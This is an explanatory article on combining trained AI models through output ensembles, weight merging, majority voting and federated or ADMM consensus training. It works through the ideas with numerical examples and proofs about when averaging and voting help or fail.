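# Combining separately trained AI models: ensembles, parameter averaging and consensus training

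## What it means to combine trained models

Combining trained models means making several separately trained AI models act as one. A team can let every model answer and combine the answers, average the numbers inside the models to get one new model, or train copies side by side and regularly bring them back into agreement. The usual motive is cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the data, specialised labour and computing power for a leading general-purpose system now cost hundreds of millions of US dollars. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, hosts over a million of them. Someone with two good models and little money would like one model with the strengths of both. Safety can also be a motive. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language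 Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes work that mixes the outputs of a small benign model into those of a large one to limit the damage from poisoned training data.

### Parameters, loss and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and how the units are connected. Two models with the same architecture have the same slots for weights, even if training has filled them with different values.

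Training needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the model's outputs are on some data. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. A training step moves every parameter a short way against its slope:

new w = w − η × gradient at w

where w stands for all the parameters together and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Repeating this many times is most of what training consists of. Fine-tuning is the same procedure with a different start: it begins from an already trained base model and continues on a narrower set of data. Lotfi and colleagues, for instance, work with a public library of 256 fine-tuned versions of one base model, Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each version comes from its own task.

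Whether averaging parameters makes sense depends on the shape of the loss. For a model with one parameter, the loss can be plotted as a curve. If the loss is convex, the curve is shaped like a bowl, and a straight line between any two points on it never dips below the curve. The midpoint between two parameter settings therefore can't have a higher loss than the average of their losses, so averaging two good settings gives another good one. The loss (w² − 1)² is non-convex. It has two valleys, at w = −1 and w = 1, both with loss 0. Averaging these settings gives w = 0, which is at the top of the hump between the valleys and has a loss of 1.

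A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, so a training step based on the exact gradient leaves the parameters unchanged. If the loss is convex, every stationary point is a best solution. In the two-valley example, the valley bottoms are stationary, but so is the top of the hump. With more parameters there are also saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. So when the loss is not convex, a theorem that a method reaches a stationary point does not guarantee that it reaches a best solution, or even the bottom of a valley.

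Neural-network losses are non-convex, but this may be less of a problem than it sounds. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys work in which networks with far more parameters than their task needs have large connected regions of good solutions instead of isolated minima.

### What a language model puts out

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of each token drawn, including the end marker. If a model assigns 0.5 to the first token, 0.4 to the second and 0.9 to stopping there, the two-token text has probability 0.18. A language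 model is therefore a probability distribution over all possible texts, which is how *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it.

The usual training loss is computed from the same numbers. Calvin University's course notes *376 Unit 1* describe minimising this loss as minimising surprise. They define the loss on each token as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

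### Combining outputs

An ensemble keeps its member models separate and combines what they put out each time someone uses them. The simplest rule for language models is a weighted average of the next-token probabilities,

p(next token) = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₙpₙ

with weights λ that are non-negative and sum to one. Other rules exist. Multiplying the probabilities (a geometric mean, after rescaling) favours outputs that every model finds likely, where the arithmetic average keeps alive anything that one model likes. Pooling is the general name for merging several distributions into one by such a rule.

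Averaging models' probabilities at each token can give a different result from averaging them over the whole text. Suppose one model gives probability 0.9 to each of two tokens in a row, and another gives 0.1 to each. Averaging the probabilities of the two-token text gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, while averaging token by token gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging over the whole text amounts to picking a model at random and letting it write everything, whereas averaging token by token amounts to picking at random again for each token.

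Multiplying probabilities token by token can give very different results from multiplying the probabilities of whole texts. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-2, a small older language model, on two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to try to get physicists who were also authors. Multiplying at each token put too much weight on endings like "a great guy.", because "a" is a likely next word under both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan." The researchers then scored the same 200 completions under a single prompt that asked for a physicist and author. Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-text scores and 0.090 with the token-level scores. The experiment used only one model with two prompts, and the researchers present it as a toy example. Still, it shows that "combine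 the outputs" does not fully describe a method. Most people work token by token anyway, because the exact whole-text product requires a sum over infinitely many possible texts.

Ensemble members can have different architectures, but averaging their next-token probabilities requires access to those probabilities, which a company selling a model may not offer. It also requires a way to match up vocabularies, since different models often split text into different tokens. *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community* (2024) pools all the vocabularies into one list and maps each model's probabilities onto it. Chan and colleagues instead combine predictions at the level of bytes, which every model's text shares. When averaging isn't possible, people can combine finished answers, for example by voting among candidates, which requires only the text. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different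 Vocabularies* (2025) describes earlier work on translation that took this approach.

Using an ensemble of n models takes about n runs per answer and enough memory to hold all n models. Running the members in parallel on separate chips saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation, and each step takes as long as the slowest member.

### Combining parameters, after training or during it

Merging takes finished models and averages their weights slot by slot:

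w = λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + … + λₙwₙ

Merging produces a single model that takes as much computing power to run as any one of the original models. Eight models with 7 billion parameters each make an ensemble of 56 billion parameters, or a merged model of 7 billion. Merging requires the models' weights, so it can't include a model that is available only through a company's interface. It doesn't require the training data or much computing power.

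They also need matching architectures, because otherwise their parameters do not correspond. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, describe one way around this, called FuseChat. It first trains a separate model to imitate each original, using the same architecture for all of them, and then merges the imitations. This requires more training, which merging was supposed to avoid.

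Averaging can also happen during training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) did this in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* to train on data that stays on people's phones. In each round, a server sends the current parameters to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own data for a while and sends it back. The server then averages the returned copies, weighting each by the phone's number of examples, and the next round starts from that average.

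If each phone takes only a single gradient step on all its data, this is equivalent to ordinary training. Each copy is then the shared w minus η times a local gradient, so averaging the copies gives w minus η times the average gradient, which is the step that one machine with all those phones' data would have taken. Crisostomi's *Model Merging* (2026) therefore treats the gradient averaging in large training runs as a rudimentary kind of merging. The equality generally fails once each phone takes several steps, because later gradients are computed at points where the copies differ. McMahan and colleagues accepted this because phones have slow connections, and doing more local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with the one-step version.

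Devices can average their parameters without a central server. In *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* (2025), they send parameters to their neighbours and average those they receive. A related approach, consensus optimisation, adds a constraint to the training problem that all copies must end up with equal parameters. In each case, the copies must share an architecture and communicate regularly, and the result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than one copy.

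### Two identical functions with a useless average

Running one network with averaged weights takes less compute than running two networks and averaging their outputs, but the results can differ. Networks with one input x and two hidden units are enough to show this. Network A computes relu(x) − relu(−x). For positive x, the first term is x and the second is 0; for negative x, the first is 0 and subtracting the second gives x. So A outputs x for every input. Network B is A with its two hidden units swapped.

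| | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Weight out of unit 1 | Weight out of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B also outputs x, because the order in which a network adds up its units' outputs doesn't change the sum. Averaging the outputs of A and B therefore gives x, but averaging their weights sets every weight to 0, so the resulting network outputs 0 for every input.

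A network a fraction t of the way from A to B outputs (1 − 2t)²x, so a quarter of the way along, the output has already fallen to x/4. If the task is to output x, with squared error as the loss, A and B are both perfect and the midpoint has the highest loss on the line between them. The midpoint is also a stationary point, because all four weights are 0 there and changing any single one leaves the output at 0. Every slope is therefore zero, and gradient descent starting from the midpoint would never leave it.

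All-zero weights are a special case. When averaging fails, the resulting network usually still computes something. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes two networks, each with two inputs and two outputs, that compute the same function but have their hidden units in swapped order. For the input (0, 1), both give (0, 2), but the network made by averaging their weights gives (3, 1). The averaged network's two hidden units are identical, so it has lost one of its two features, and its first output is three times its second for every input.

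The same thing can happen inside a real language model. *No Free Swap* (2026) looked for layers of a 24-layer network that could be swapped with little harm, took the most interchangeable pair, layers 4 and 5, and replaced both with their average. The network failed catastrophically, which the paper attributes to the layers being close in function but far apart in parameters. The parallel with combining separate models is loose, because these layers belong to one model. But any network with hidden units can have them reordered in ways that leave its function unchanged, and nothing makes two training runs from different random starts settle on the same order.

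### What proofs, experiments and surveys can establish

Song and Zheng prove a bound on the loss of a model made by averaging the parameters of two others. A loss is smooth with constant L if its gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved. For any such loss, convex or not, the averaged model's loss exceeds the mean of the two original losses by at most (L/8) × (distance between the two models' parameters)². This gives a reason to expect better merges among models fine-tuned from one base, since their parameters tend to stay close together. However, the loss of a relu network isn't strictly smooth, because relu has a kink at zero, and for a large model L may be impossible to determine. If L or the distance is large, the bound still allows the averaged model to have a much higher loss than the originals.

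McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, giving each network its own 600 images and 240 training steps. When the two networks started from different random weights, averaging their weights produced a bad model. When they started from the same random weights, the averaged model had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either original network. The training recipe was the same in both cases, so the shared start is the natural explanation. However, the networks had only about 200,000 parameters each, and the experiment doesn't establish what happens with 2.8 billion parameters or when the two models learn different tasks.

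Surveys of existing models and developers' reports cover larger models than most academic experiments do. Crisostomi reports that roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models, are merged. That is decent evidence that merging is common and can yield models good enough to enter. It is much weaker evidence that merging made them good, because people choose which models to submit, most failed merges are never submitted, and the leaderboard doesn't pair merged models with unmerged versions for comparison. Developers' reports on their own full-scale training runs usually lack such a comparison too, since few developers can afford to repeat a run of that size without averaging.

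## Proofs about averaged predictions and majority votes

Under squared error or log loss, the two most common losses, the average of several models' predictions can't have a higher loss than those predictions have on average, however different the models are. This is because both losses are convex in the prediction. Averaging the models' weights has no such guarantee, because a network's loss is non-convex in its weights. Majority votes don't have one either, and whether they help depends on how accurate the models are and how often they are wrong on the same inputs.

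### Squared error and the spread of the members

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how much averaging helps when models predict a number. Let y be the true value, vᵢ the prediction of member i, and v̄ the average of the predictions. Each member's miss has two parts:

vᵢ − y = (vᵢ − v̄) + (v̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

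(vᵢ − y)² = (vᵢ − v̄)² + 2(vᵢ − v̄)(v̄ − y) + (v̄ − y)²

Now average this over the members. The factor v̄ − y is the same for all of them, and the differences vᵢ − v̄ average to zero, so the middle term vanishes. What remains, after moving one term across, is the ambiguity decomposition:

(v̄ − y)² = average of (vᵢ − y)² − average of (vᵢ − v̄)²

The squared error of the averaged prediction equals the members' average squared error minus their average spread around it, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. The same derivation works for a weighted average if the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

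Suppose the truth is 10 and three models predict 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their mean is 11, and their squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The squared error of the mean is 7 − 6 = 1, which is far below the models' average but only equal to the error of the best model, which also predicted 11.

Leaving out the model that predicted 14 improves the result. The mean of 8 and 11 is 9.5, with a squared error of 0.25. The spread falls from 6 to 2.25, but the average error falls further, from 7 to 2.5. So more disagreement helps only if it raises the average error by less than it raises the spread. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a member can be so inaccurate, or so similar to the others, that its best weight is zero.

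The spread doesn't involve y, so anyone can compute it without knowing the true values. Because the left-hand side can't be negative, the members' average error on an input is at least as large as their spread. Wide disagreement therefore proves that some members are wrong, but members that agree can also be wrong. If all three models predict 14, the spread is 0 and the error is 16.

Deliberately creating disagreement had mixed results even in the original paper. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on 200 examples of a square wave, withholding different examples from each. Withholding 40 examples per network gave about the same ensemble error as withholding none, and in other set-ups withholding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of digit-recognition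 networks with 20 hidden units and with 100. The smaller networks disagreed more, but the larger ones made the better ensemble because each was more accurate.

### Pooling probabilities

Models that output probabilities offer a choice of averages. The arithmetic pool is the weighted average already described, and a(y) stands for the probability it gives to an answer y. The geometric pool multiplies the models' probabilities pᵢ(y), using the same weights λᵢ as exponents:

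g(y) = p₁(y)^λ₁ × … × pₙ(y)^λₙ / Z

where Z is the sum of the products in the numerator over all possible answers, so that the pooled probabilities add up to one.

Under log loss, neither pool does worse than the average member. For the arithmetic pool this follows from the shape of the logarithm: the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, so the pool's loss, minus the log of a(y), is at most the members' average loss. For the geometric pool, taking logs gives

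loss of the pool = average loss of the members + log Z

A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. The arithmetic means sum to one over all answers, so Z is at most one and log Z is at most zero.

Wood and colleagues show that this is the ambiguity decomposition with −log Z in place of the spread. *Combining Predictors* traces this version to joint work with Krogh. Like the spread, −log Z doesn't depend on which answer is true, but the arithmetic pool's gain does. The table gives log losses for two models and their equally weighted pools on a question with two possible answers.

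| | Probabilities of the two answers | Loss if the first is true | Loss if the second is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Model B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average of the two losses | | 0.399 | 1.498 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| Geometric pool | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.288 | 1.386 |

The geometric pool's loss is about 0.11 lower than the two models' average loss, whichever answer is true. The arithmetic pool's loss is lower than that average by 0.04 if the first answer is true and by 0.29 if the second is. In either case, one of the two models has a lower loss than both pools.

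Over many questions, a pool can beat every member if different members do well on different questions. Suppose A gives the true answer 0.9 on one question and 0.1 on the next, while B does the reverse. Each model has an average loss of 1.20. The arithmetic and geometric pools both give the true answer 0.5 each time, for a loss of 0.69. But the proofs don't guarantee that members will differ in this way. If one model is better on every question, an equally weighted arithmetic pool will do worse than that model alone. A single member that gives the true answer almost no probability can also make a geometric pool give it almost none, which matters most when some members can't be trusted.

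For language models, the log loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the guarantee also covers pools formed token by token. It applies only to scoring existing text, so a pool that generates its own text may still give wrong answers more often than its members do.

### Majority votes with independent errors

When each model gives only an answer, without probabilities, the convexity argument no longer applies. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question and split two to one. If the two are right, the majority vote has an error rate of zero and the members average one third, so voting helped. If the one is right, the vote has an error rate of one and the members average two thirds, so voting hurt. The amount of disagreement is the same in both cases. Wood and colleagues prove that when the loss counts wrong answers, the difference between the ensemble's error rate and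 the average error rate of its members always depends on the correct answers, whatever rule combines the votes.

Any guarantee for voting therefore needs an assumption about the voters. The classic guarantee is the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher and mathematician. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), he used it to argue that a decision is more likely to be right when more people take part. The theorem assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options, that each is right with the same probability p, above one half, and that their errors are independent. The majority's accuracy then rises with the number of voters and tends to one.

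With three voters at p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. With five voters, this rises to 0.837.

If p is below one half, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With three voters who are each right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352, and this probability tends to zero as the number of voters grows. A model that is right on most questions may still be right less than half the time on some kinds of question, and adding similar voters makes the result worse on those.

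A majority vote can also do worse than its best voter when the voters differ in accuracy. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a simple majority is the best possible rule if the voters are equally accurate and independent and both options are equally likely beforehand. But if three independent voters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their majority is right with probability only 0.792. The best rule for independent voters weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for the strong voter and 0.41 for each weak one. The two weak voters together can't outvote the strong one, so the best rule ignores them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that a majority vote did worse than the best single model, with 15 models scoring 0.843 together against 0.905 for the best one. The paper attributes the gap to shared errors, although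 unequal accuracy may have contributed.

### What correlated errors change

Independence is a strong assumption for language models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, point out that these models often share training data, biases from later training, and cues in the prompt. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* describes the extreme case, in which all voters always vote alike and the majority is right with a single voter's probability p, no matter how many voters there are.

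For the cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between one voter's being right and another's. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives what this does to the vote share, the fraction of N voters who are right. Each voter contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Adding these up and dividing by N² gives

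variance of the vote share = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ = 0, the variance shrinks to zero as N grows. If ρ is positive, it never falls below ρp(1 − p). Dividing N by the factor in brackets gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, ten voters are equivalent to 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones. As N grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

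Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, take this correction from survey statistics, where people sampled from the same cluster tend to give similar answers. The ceiling depends on the correlation staying the same as the group grows. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that the ceiling isn't a general bound for groups in which some pairs are more alike than others. If each new member is different enough to lower the average correlation, the effective number can keep rising. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's model, when the correlation falls in proportion to 1/√N, the effective number grows roughly as √N.

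The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, which doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a result about the majority's error rate directly. Suppose the voters share some circumstance, such as the difficulty of the question, and err independently once it is fixed. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate tends to the probability that the shared circumstance pushes each voter's accuracy below one half. If this never happens, the majority still converges to the truth, but more slowly.

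Two invented groups of voters show how much this matters. In the first, every voter has accuracy 0.8 on three quarters of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. In the second, every voter has accuracy 0.6 on three quarters of the questions and is always right on the rest. Both groups have an overall accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 1/7, so their effective numbers are the same.

| Accuracy of the majority | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | Limit for very many voters |
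|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, accuracy 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.922 | 1 |
| Accuracy 0.8 on most questions, 0.4 on the rest | 0.70 | 0.760 | 0.803 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy 0.6 on most questions, 1 on the rest | 0.70 | 0.736 | 0.815 | 1 |

The first group does better with three voters, but its accuracy peaks at eleven and then declines. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the hard quarter of the questions.

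### Choosing members when errors are correlated

Running every available model on every question is expensive. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) studies how to choose k models from a larger pool for true-or-false questions. It assumes a combining rule that picks the more likely answer given the full pattern of votes.

They first prove that if errors are independent and every model is right more than half the time, the k most accurate models are the best choice. The proof relies on the fact that adding noise to a model's answers can simulate a less accurate model. For example, if a model errs 20% of the time and we flip its answer at random a third of the time, the resulting answer is wrong with probability 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.4. Adding noise can't improve a decision, so replacing a chosen model with a more accurate one never makes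 the decision worse.

The imitation fails when errors are correlated, because the noisy copy has the right error rate but doesn't make its errors on the same questions as the model it replaces. Suppose the three most accurate models in a pool have accuracy 0.8 and always give identical answers, so their majority vote is also right 80% of the time. Replacing two of them with models of accuracy 0.75 whose errors are independent raises the majority's accuracy to 86%. The most accurate models can still be the best choice when errors are correlated, but accuracy alone no longer guarantees it.

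Turkmen and colleagues then derive what one more model adds. They use mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

gain = information in the new vote about the truth − overlap of the new vote with the existing votes + overlap of the new model's errors with the existing errors

This form holds if errors don't depend on whether the true answer is yes or no; otherwise there is a correction term. The last term, for shared errors, has a plus sign because the middle term already penalises all agreement, including that of two good models that are both right, and the last term offsets part of that penalty. In the tests, a rule that used only the first two terms even picked GPT-4.1-nano, which ranked 11th of 12 in accuracy.

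The paper also proves that error can level off above zero however many models take part. It gives each model a hidden score on each question,

Z = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ

where U is a random number shared by all models, ξ is noise specific to one model, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The model errs when Z falls below a threshold that matches its error rate. For a fixed U, the errors are independent, so in a very large group the share of wrong votes settles at a value that depends only on U. When U is low enough, that share exceeds one half and the majority is wrong. If every model has accuracy α, this happens with probability

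Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, the floor is about 17%. No better way of counting the votes can remove it, because in this symmetric model the majority vote is already the best rule.

That floor comes from the normal distribution, which always leaves some chance of a question so hard that most models fail on it. The second invented group in the table above has positively correlated errors but no floor. The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, which differs from the correlation between their errors. For models that err 30% of the time, a ρ of 0.3 corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.18.

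Turkmen and colleagues tested their selection method on 8,366 true-or-false items made from medical exam questions, using 12 models from 2024 and 2025. They used 80% of the items to estimate how the models' votes were correlated and the rest for testing. The best single model had an error rate of 17.1%. The five most accurate models together reached 17.0%, and five models chosen by the new method reached 16.3%. The 0.7-point difference between the two groups is slightly smaller than the standard deviation across the 30 evaluations, which was 0.8 points. The new method gained largely by combining models from different developers, whereas choosing by accuracy selected four OpenAI models in a row.

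On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, six models chosen by the new method had an error of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models. The gap narrowed to 0.4 points when the six most accurate models used a plain majority vote instead. On film reviews, where hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.90, the gains were too small to distinguish from noise.

Using all 12 models on the medical questions raised the error to 18.8%. The theory can't explain this rise, since extra votes never make a combining rule less accurate if it uses the true probabilities. But the rule has to estimate those probabilities from only about 6,700 items, and 12 models can produce 4,096 patterns of votes. The researchers give this estimation problem as the main reason that large groups did worse.

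### What the theorems leave to measurement

None of these theorems gives a value for ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates it by scoring each model's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, correlating the scores of every pair of models, and averaging the correlations. This requires questions with trusted answers, which measuring the spread in Krogh and Vedelsby's formula does not, and the estimate may not carry over to other questions or models.

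A single average also leaves out how the errors cluster. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model with a shared hidden factor, like the one above, to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. It then uses the fitted model to choose how many votes a committee should require when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse. The accuracy of an ordinary majority vote depends most on how often a question leaves most of the models with less than a one-half chance of answering correctly, and two groups with the same accuracy and the same ρ can differ widely in how often this happens.

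## Proofs about training separate copies toward one set of parameters

Hospitals that can't share patient records can each train a copy of a model on their own data and use consensus optimisation to end up with a single model. Written out, the consensus problem is:

minimise f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), subject to xᵢ = z for every i

Here xᵢ stands for the parameters of client i's copy, fᵢ for that client's loss on its own data, and z for the shared parameters. The solution is the z with the lowest total loss, whereas each client would train alone without the constraint.

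Two clients with one parameter each are enough to compare the methods. Let their losses be f₁(x) = x²/2 and f₂(x) = 5(x − 1)². Client 1's loss is lowest at x = 0, and client 2's is lowest at x = 1. The slope of the total loss is x + 10(x − 1), which is zero at x = 10/11, or about 0.909. This joint optimum is close to client 2's minimum because client 2's loss rises much faster as x moves away from its minimum.

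### ADMM step by step

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) dates from the 1970s. Boyd, Parikh and colleagues (2011), in *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, made it popular for problems whose data sit on many machines. Each client keeps an extra number per parameter, a multiplier uᵢ, which starts at zero. A round has three updates:

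1. Each client sets xᵢ to the value that minimises fᵢ(xᵢ) + uᵢxᵢ + (ρ/2)(xᵢ − z)².
2. A server sets z to the average of xᵢ + uᵢ/ρ over all clients.
3. Each client adds ρ(xᵢ − z) to its uᵢ.

The squared term in the first update penalises distance from the shared value, and ρ (here a penalty weight, not a correlation) sets how heavily. The multiplier accumulates past disagreement. If a client's copy stays above z, its uᵢ rises, which makes high values of xᵢ more expensive in the next round. With ρ = 2 and a start at z = 0, the two clients go through these values:

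| Round | x₁ | x₂ | z | u₁ (u₂ is its negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.417 | −0.833 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.833 | 0.694 | −1.111 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.856 | 0.845 | −1.134 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.880 | 0.910 | −1.073 |
| Limit | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 | −0.909 |

The shared value overshoots to 0.930 in round 5 before it settles at the joint optimum. It can't settle anywhere else. Suppose another round would change nothing. Then every xᵢ equals z, since otherwise the third update would change uᵢ. The first update then makes the slope of fᵢ at z equal to −uᵢ. The multipliers always sum to zero after a round, so the slopes do too, and z is a stationary point of the total loss.

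The multipliers are essential to this. FedProx, a well-known method for training on scattered data, uses the penalty without them. With the same penalty weight of 2, it would settle at 0.714 in this example. *Federated Optimization with Doubly Regularized Drift Correction* (Jiang, Rodomanov and Stich, 2024) shows more generally that FedProx usually moves away from the joint optimum even if it starts there.

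### What changes when the losses are not convex

The argument about resting points does not assume convexity, but convexity affects whether ADMM comes to rest at all and how good the resting point is. Chang, Hong and colleagues (2015) summarise earlier results in *Asynchronous Distributed ADMM for Large-Scale Optimization*. For convex losses, the error after k rounds is at most proportional to 1/k. If the losses are also smooth and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. Every stationary point of a convex loss is a best solution, so ADMM finds the optimum when the losses are convex.

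Hong, Luo and Razaviyayn (2014) proved in *Convergence Analysis of Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* that, for certain consensus problems with non-convex losses, ADMM converges to the set of stationary solutions if ρ is large enough. The required size of ρ depends on how fast the gradients of the fᵢ can change.

The double-well loss (x² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1, shows how the penalty affects agreement. Suppose two clients both have this loss and start at z = 0. With ρ = 2, each client's first update has two equally good solutions, one on either side of zero. If the clients pick opposite sides, they never agree, and over the following rounds they approach a cycle of swapping between −0.866 and 0.866 while z stays at 0. With ρ = 10, the only solution to each first update is 0, so the copies agree immediately and stay there, at the local maximum between the two minima.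 A large penalty can therefore make the copies agree on a bad point. This start is a special case, though, because from z = 0.1 the copies would move together to the minimum at 1.

In *CADMM-Prox* (July 2026), Du, Wu and colleagues sort the known proofs by whether the losses are convex and whether they have kinks.

| | Smooth losses | Losses with kinks |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Proved | Proved |
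| Non-convex | Proved, with conditions on ρ | Earlier proofs require clients to update one after another and part of the loss to be smooth |

Their own method is for the last cell and lets all clients update at once. It requires semi-convex losses, which become convex when some quadratic (α/2)x² is added. The double-well loss qualifies with α = 4, because its curvature never falls below −4. The method picks a reference point v and adds (γ/2)(x − v)² to every loss, with γ larger than α. It runs ordinary ADMM on these convex losses until their total is lower than at v, then moves v to the new point and repeats. Each move lowers the original total loss by at least (nγ/2) times the squared distance moved. The total can't fall without limit, so the moves must shrink to zero.

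This result does not guarantee that the steps add up to a finite distance. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also shrink to zero, and their squares have a finite sum, but their total length is infinite. The result is also limited because the rule for moving v accepts any decrease, however small. Du and colleagues claim only that the limit lies near a generalised stationary point, which can be defined even where a function has kinks. They tested the method on recovering a five-number signal from 50 clients' measurements. Ordinary ADMM, which has no guarantee for this problem, got close faster but oscillated more.

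Semi-convexity also seems to exclude ordinary relu networks. For example, a network with one weight w, input 1 and target 1 has the loss (1 − relu(w))², whose slope drops suddenly from 0 to −2 at w = 0. The slope of a convex function never falls, and adding a quadratic can't remove a sudden drop, so no α is large enough.

Another practical difficulty with ADMM is that each round takes as long as its slowest client. Chang and colleagues let the server proceed with whichever clients have reported, as long as no client's values are more than a fixed number of rounds old. They prove that this method converges to stationary points of the constrained problem, even for non-convex losses, if the penalties suit the longest delay. They also found that a slightly different order of updates can prevent convergence even for convex losses.

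### Federated averaging and client drift

Minimising a neural network's loss in every round takes a lot of computation. Federated averaging (FedAvg), the procedure that McMahan and colleagues used on phones, instead takes K gradient steps on each client before the server averages the copies. It uses no multipliers or penalty.

In the two-client example, take a learning rate of 0.05. Each local step multiplies client 1's x by 0.95 and halves client 2's distance from 1. The average stops changing at

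z = (1 − 0.5ᴷ) / ((1 − 0.95ᴷ) + (1 − 0.5ᴷ))

| Local steps per round | FedAvg settles at | Total loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.713 | 0.665 |
| Until each client is finished | 0.5 | 1.375 |

With one local step, FedAvg is the same as gradient descent on the average loss and finds the optimum. With ten, client 2 has nearly reached 1 and barely moves with further steps, while client 1 is still moving toward 0. The more local steps the clients take, the less it matters that client 2's loss is steeper. The last row shows the result when both clients train to convergence and are averaged once. Each then counts equally, regardless of how much averaging raises its loss.

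Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020) call this client drift in *SCAFFOLD*. A smaller learning rate reduces the drift but removes most of the benefit of local steps. At a rate of 0.005 with K = 10, FedAvg settles at 0.891 and closes 23% of the remaining gap per round. One local step per round at 0.05 closes 27.5% with a tenth of the computation and converges to the correct point.

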